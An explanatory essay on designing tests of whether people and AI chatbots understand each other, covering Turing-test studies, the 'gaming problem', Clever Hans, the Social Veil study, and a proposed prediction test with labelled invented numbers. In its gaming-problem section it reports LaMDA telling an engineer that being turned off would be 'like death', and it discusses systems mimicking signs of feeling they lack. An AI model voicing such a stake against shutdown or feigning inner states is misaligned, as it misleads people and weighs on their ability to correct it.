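In 2025 Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen reported that a language model had passed the Turing test. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people took part, and interrogators talked to a person and an AI system side by side, usually for five minutes. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish version of the test. The researchers had predicted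 that judges would spot the model, but after 36 games, 17 final judgements were right, 16 were wrong and 3 judges were undecided.

GPT-4.5 did this well only when told to play a particular character. Without that instruction, it was picked as the human 36% of the time. Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing how much they knew, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is.

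Being humanlike is different from understanding a human. An interrogator isn't trying to get anything across, so a system can pass by being vague, funny and a bit bored. A chatbot that says it is a chatbot fails at once, however well it understands the interrogator. Ruth's most perceptive friend might fail too if she wrote stiffly enough. Davidson's complaint that typing hides how a machine's words connect with things still applies.

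*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) used a more personal version of the game. Interrogators knew both of the other players and had up to ten minutes to work out which one was impersonating the other. The players discussed problems like how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers also built a system to impersonate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's messages. Interrogators chose the system as the real author in 7 of 10 rounds against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and in 7 of 20 rounds against the author. With so few rounds, neither result differs detectably from chance.

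If a larger study confirmed that the system imitates the author better than the author's friends do, it would illustrate how different imitating someone is from understanding them. The friends presumably understand the author better than a program that searches old messages does, but few people can write like their friends on demand.

Imitating someone's style is also different from knowing what they think. Wellyanto and colleagues cite research on "digital twins", models that stand in for a particular person, based on their answers to more than 500 survey questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' responses and the person's own was only 0.20. The twins did only slightly better than a model with no information about the person, which suggests they mostly captured what people in general would say.

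### The gaming problem

A friend who understands Ruth puts her point in different words, remembers what matters to her and says something like "I see why that hurt." A system trained on human writing can reproduce these signs of understanding because the writing is full of them.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. Their *Aeon* essay, also carried by York University's YFile (2023), is about sentience, the capacity to feel. Scientists test for pain in animals by looking for markers, such as nursing a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus once it becomes severe enough. An octopus that does these things has not learned from human writing what people find convincing, whereas LaMDA had when it told a Google engineer that being turned off would be "exactly like death for me".

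A system can mislead people without intending to. Andrews and Birch describe a robotic patient at Imperial College London that helps trainee doctors learn how hard to press. It registers pressure and makes the facial expression a person typically would. The robot's grimace is no evidence of pain, although the same grimace would be good evidence in a person.

Andrews and Birch conclude that a test for sentience should look for deep features of how a system works that the system can't pick up by imitating people. They think no one yet knows which features to look for, because current theories of consciousness rest on evidence from humans. That evidence can't show which features are essential to consciousness and which only accompany it in us. They recommend studying animals such as octopuses and bees, in which sentience may have evolved independently.

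The gaming problem is less serious for understanding than for feeling. A system can produce the words "I'm afraid" without any fear, but it can't keep answering new questions correctly without some way of working out the answers. If a chatbot only "pretended" to know which poems Ruth would like, yet kept being right about unpublished poems, it would be hard to say what it lacked, except perhaps experience. A test of understanding should therefore depend heavily on whether a system is right about things it couldn't have copied, and little on whether it sounds as if it understands.

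The chatbot might still get the answers from the person testing it. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommends adapting the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals, and discusses Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do mathematics by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to tiny movements that questioners made when he reached the right number, and that he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Ruth gives her chatbot much bigger cues when she explains how she reads a line and then asks whether it agrees.

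### A score for mutual understanding

Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to score mutual understanding directly in *Social Veil*. They had pairs of AI agents act out 720 social scenes in which each agent had a private goal. In three-quarters of the scenes, one agent was instructed to communicate badly, by being vague, using an indirect style that its partner might misread, or letting emotion crowd out information. GPT-4o then read each conversation and rated the pair's mutual understanding. The scale is labelled 0 to 5, but its descriptions run from 1, for participants who talk past each other, to 5, for participants who clearly understand each other's goals, intentions and strategies.

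Vagueness lowered ratings the most. When GPT-4o mini was the partner, the average rating fell from 4.56 in normal conversations to 1.76 in vague ones.

Six people also rated a sample of 120 conversations, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79. That is good agreement, but a rater could achieve much of it just by telling deliberately garbled conversations from normal ones. GPT-4o rated the normal conversations higher than the people did, averaging 4.47 compared with 3.84.

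Replacing GPT-4o with another model made a much bigger difference. GPT-4o gave one set of vague conversations an average rating of 1.86, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, gave them 4.01. On this scale, 2 means that at least one participant systematically misunderstands, and 4 means that both understand each other's goals and miss only nuances. Xuan and colleagues point out that both models rated vague conversations lower than normal ones. That is a reason to trust the comparison between vague and normal conversations, but not the ratings themselves.

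The score's main weakness is that it comes from an onlooker. GPT-4o's prompt included both agents' private goals, so it could check whether the conversation had dealt with them, but nobody asked either agent what it thought the other's goal was. When Ruth's chatbot suggested that the poem was helping her let go of her brother, she changed the subject to "plummet". If GPT-4o had rated that conversation, it might well have given it a 5, because both participants were polite and neither showed any confusion.

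A single score for the pair also fails to show who misunderstood whom. Ruth and the chatbot might get a 3 if she understood it perfectly and it misunderstood her, or if each only partly understood the other.

Planting misunderstandings was a good idea because it shows how the partner responds to them. Xuan and colleagues told some partners to ask clarifying questions and paraphrase, but this barely helped. One model's average rating with a vague agent went from 1.91 to 1.90. However, the instructions for communicating badly included ways of blocking understanding, such as withholding confirmation, and even a very perceptive partner won't get far with someone who refuses to say yes or no.

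### What a better test would need

A better test would compare each party's idea of the other with what the other thinks. It would also have to rule out several easier ways to pass.

The test should use new, unpublished works each time. Researchers who asked writers to judge summaries of their own stories also used unpublished work. Chen and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If developers trained a model on the poems in the test, its success with those poems would be much weaker evidence of shared understanding.

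Even with an unpublished poem, a system can do quite well by saying things that are true of most poems. Researchers can check for this by comparing its responses to slightly different versions of the poem. Suppose a poem about clearing out a dead man's garage says in one version that his ladder "leans" against the wall, and in another that it "waits" there. An attentive reader should find more expectation, or more reproach, in the second version. Other changes, such as moving the scene from a Monday to a Tuesday, should make no difference. A system that finds deep significance in whichever day it is given can produce such commentary about any detail, whether or not the detail matters to the poem.

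Researchers can test whether the partners understand each other, and not just the poem, by having each predict how the other will respond to something they haven't discussed, such as a new ending. Ruth won't have given an opinion on the new ending, so the chatbot can't succeed by restating what she has said. If she records her choice privately before the chatbot makes its prediction, it can't succeed by agreeing with her either. And if the person running the session doesn't know her choice, they can't accidentally reveal it, as Clever Hans's questioners revealed answers to the horse.

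A conversation can go smoothly because the partners understand each other or because neither of them checks. Researchers can find out which by planting misunderstandings. With both parties' consent, they could alter one of Ruth's messages so that it contradicts what she said earlier, and see whether the chatbot asks about it. They could also alter one of the chatbot's replies so that it misstates her view, and see whether she objects and the chatbot then gets her view right. Unlike the agents in *Social Veil*, both would have to be willing to explain themselves. Some alterations should be harmless rewordings, so that a system that queries every message doesn't get full marks.

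A correct prediction about Ruth may show only that the chatbot knows what readers tend to like. To rule this out, researchers can have the chatbot predict her choice from somebody else's conversation about the poem. If it does just as well with that conversation, it hasn't learned anything useful about Ruth in particular. Wang and colleagues used artificial pairs in much the same way to test whether shared wording depended on a shared history.

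The test should score each party's understanding of the other separately. A good therapist may understand a client much better than the client understands the therapist, and averaging the two scores would make the relationship look more mutual than it is.

Finally, mutual understanding requires that both parties can tell they have it. Wellyanto and colleagues had interrogators use a slider to rate how likely it was that they had picked the right player. Ruth and the chatbot could likewise rate how likely their own predictions and each other's are to be correct. If Ruth repeatedly says there is an 80% chance that the chatbot will predict her choice correctly, it should be right about 80% of the time. This may work better than Laing's questionnaire, whose top level confused people, because Ruth only has to say how likely the chatbot is to be right about her.

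### An example with invented numbers

The predictions might work as follows. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. Two hundred people each discuss the unpublished poem about the garage with an AI system.
2. Everyone then sees four new endings by the poet. In one, the dead man's daughter forgives him. In another, a neighbour asks whether the ladder is for sale.
3. Each person and each system privately chooses a favourite.
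4. Each predicts the other's favourite.
5. For comparison, other people and other copies of the system predict the same favourites after reading only a stranger's conversation about the poem.

| What the prediction is based on | Correct predictions (invented) |
|---|---|
| Guessing among the four endings | 25% |
| A stranger's conversation about the poem | 45% |
| The pair's own conversation | 60% |

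The stranger's conversation is worth 20 points more than guessing. Perhaps most readers find the forgiveness too easy, and anyone who has thought about the poem can see that. Knowing this takes some understanding of readers, but not of Ruth. The part that depends on the partner is:

partner-specific gain = accuracy with own conversation − accuracy with stranger's conversation

Here the gain is 60 − 45, or 15 percentage points. There are 400 predictions of each kind, since both members of each pair make one. If we treat them as independent, the results are compatible with a true gain of about 8 to 22 points. With only 100 predictions of each kind, the range would be about 1 to 29 points, and a sceptic could reasonably wait for more data.

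If the gain is real, something in the pairs' own conversations helped them predict each other. Knowledge of poetry or of readers in general can't explain the gain, because the predictors who read a stranger's conversation had that knowledge too. Flattery can't explain it either, because nobody saw their partner's choice.

The gain doesn't show how the predictors made their predictions. Ruth may have typed, "I can't stand endings where everyone forgives everyone," in which case the chatbot only had to remember this and rule out one ending. Researchers could check this with a simple program that picks the ending sharing the most words with what she said she liked. If the program also reached 60%, there would be no reason to credit the chatbot with more than matching words. A prediction that required the chatbot to put together different things she said would be better evidence of understanding.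 For example, Ruth might have mentioned that she was grateful when people kept asking practical questions at her brother's funeral, and the chatbot might have worked out that she would choose the ending with the neighbour and the ladder.

Talking may also have led the partners to like the same endings. Each could then predict the other's favourite by naming their own, without thinking about the other, so the most informative cases are those in which their favourites differ.

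An outsider who read the pair's own conversation might also get 60% right. That would suggest that the chatbot had gained nothing from being the one Ruth was talking to. It wouldn't show that the chatbot had failed to understand her, since the outsider might understand her too.

The 60% is also an average. Suppose the systems were right about people 70% of the time, people were right about the systems 50% of the time, and both would have scored 45% with a stranger's conversation. The systems would have gained 25 points and the people only 5. That would be decent evidence that the systems understood their partners, but weak evidence that the understanding was mutual.

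People might predict badly because the systems are hard to understand, or because the systems have no settled favourites. If a system with the same conversation in its context window chose its most frequent favourite only 70% of the time when asked repeatedly, nobody could expect to predict its choices more accurately than that. Researchers should also ask people for their own favourites again a week later, since those may not be much steadier. The choice of the stranger's conversation that people read matters too. If it is with a similar AI system, it may reveal nearly as much about the partner's taste as a conversation with the partner would. The gain would then be small because the systems are alike, even if people had understood them.

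A correct prediction can also rest on the wrong reason. The chatbot might predict that Ruth will choose the neighbour because she likes jokes, when she chose him because he is the only character who doesn't want her to feel anything. Researchers could have Ruth and the chatbot write down their reasons, then mix the chatbot's explanation of her choice with explanations of the same choice that it wrote for other people. If Ruth could pick out the explanation written for her, and thought it was right, that would be much better evidence of shared understanding than the prediction alone.

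The linguist David Schlangen develops similar tests, called dialogue games, in which players use language to reach a defined goal and researchers measure whether they reach it. But *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* (Schlangen, 2025) argues that even a perfect model of someone's behaviour would leave out the commitment a person takes on by making a claim, for which they can suffer if the claim proves baseless. Schlangen thinks that a chatbot has no reasons to care for itself, so nobody can really sanction it, and it therefore can't assert anything. This seems too strong as an objection to the test, because someone can understand Ruth without promising her anything. But it does help explain why she might value "I understand" more from a friend than from a chatbot, even if both had predicted her choices equally well.

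### Looking inside

Researchers can also look for signs of a shared interpretation in people's brain activity. In *Shared understanding of narratives is correlated with shared neural responses*, Nguyen, Vanderwal and Hasson scanned people while they watched a seven-minute animation of moving geometric shapes acting out a complicated story, or listened to a narration of it. According to *Shared understanding and social connection*, a review of this kind of research, people who used similar language to recall the story had shown more similar brain activity. Researchers typically measure this similarity by correlating moment-to-moment activity in the same region of two people's brains.

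People might have similar brain activity because they saw the same shapes, even if they interpreted them differently. *Neural representations of naturalistic events are updated* describes an experiment that controlled for this by showing everyone the same film. Some viewers knew in advance that a character who seems to be a doctor is a ghost, while others learned this at the end. In some brain regions, viewers who thought he was a doctor had activity patterns more like each other's than like those of viewers who knew he was a ghost. When they recalled the film afterwards, the patterns of those who had learned the twist at the end became more like the patterns of those who had known it all along.

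Such differences can be small. *Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension* found that giving listeners different contexts for a story changed their brain activity only modestly. The differences also show only whether people understand a story alike, not whether they understand each other. People who understand each other may be doing different things. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Clicking* (2018), Hasson compares a good conversation to dancing with a partner, in which the two make complementary moves.

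A language model has no regions that correspond to Ruth's brain regions, so researchers couldn't correlate their activity directly. They could instead check whether passages that produce similar activity in Ruth also do so in the model. Suppose both read ten passages from an unpublished story. For each of the 45 possible pairs, researchers could calculate how similar Ruth's brain activity was during the two passages, then do the same for the model's internal activity. If the two lists of 45 numbers correlated, Ruth and the model would be grouping the passages in similar ways. But they might group two passages together only because both mention rain.

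The experiment with the ghost suggests a better comparison. Researchers could precede the same ten passages with a sentence revealing that the narrator is dead. Any added sentence will change the model's activity somewhat, so they would also need a control, such as a sentence revealing that the narrator is left-handed. They could then test whether the sentence about the death changes the model's activity most in the passages where it changes people's interpretations most.

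*Social Veil* shows why a test should keep the wording the same across conversations. Xuan and colleagues found that one small model's internal activity formed separate clusters for normal, vague, indirect and emotional conversations. They take the clusters as evidence that the communication problems they planted were realistic. But the conversations also differed in wording, so the clusters don't show that the model represented how well the participants understood each other.

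Correlations would not show whether the model uses what researchers have found. They could test this by changing the model's activity, as Anthropic's researchers did with a pattern representing the Golden Gate Bridge. They could remove the sentence about the death and add back the pattern of activity it had produced. If the model uses that pattern, it should then interpret the story as if the narrator were dead.

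The most useful finding for mutual understanding would be a representation of Ruth's view that is separate from the model's own. If researchers found a pattern that seemed to represent her dislike of easy forgiveness, they could weaken it. The model should then get worse at predicting her favourite ending, but its own favourite should stay the same. If its own favourite changed too, the model might just be treating her taste as its own. Nobody could do the same to Ruth, so this part of the test could check only the model's understanding of her.

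### What each result would show

What these results would show depends on what understanding is. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists debating whether an AI system understands anxiety, who appeal to its internal layers, its test scores, its history and its experience. They will talk past each other unless they say which of these they take understanding to depend on. It would help if researchers decided before running the test what each result would mean:

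| What understanding is, or requires | Results that would count for it | Results that would count against it | Results that could not bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right abilities | The system interprets altered poems correctly, repairs planted misunderstandings and predicts Ruth better after their own conversation | Its success disappears with unpublished poems, or a stranger's conversation helps it just as much | What happens inside it, if it would handle other new cases equally well |
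| The right internal structure | Its activity follows the interpretation when the words stay the same, and changing that activity changes its predictions | Its correct answers come from stored phrases or matching words | How it came to have the structure |
| The right causal history, as an added requirement | Its view of Ruth comes from its dealings with her | Its view of her comes from someone else who happens to be like her | Its scores and internal activity on their own, since a system with a different history could have the same ones |
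| Subjective experience, as an added requirement | Nobody knows yet, though features that proved essential to sentience in many unrelated animals might count | The absence of those features | Its predictions, and anything it writes about its feelings |
| Whatever makes it useful to say that the system understands | People predict it and deal with it better when they assume that it understands | The assumption leads them to expect things it can't do | Its internal activity, unless knowing about this helps people deal with it |
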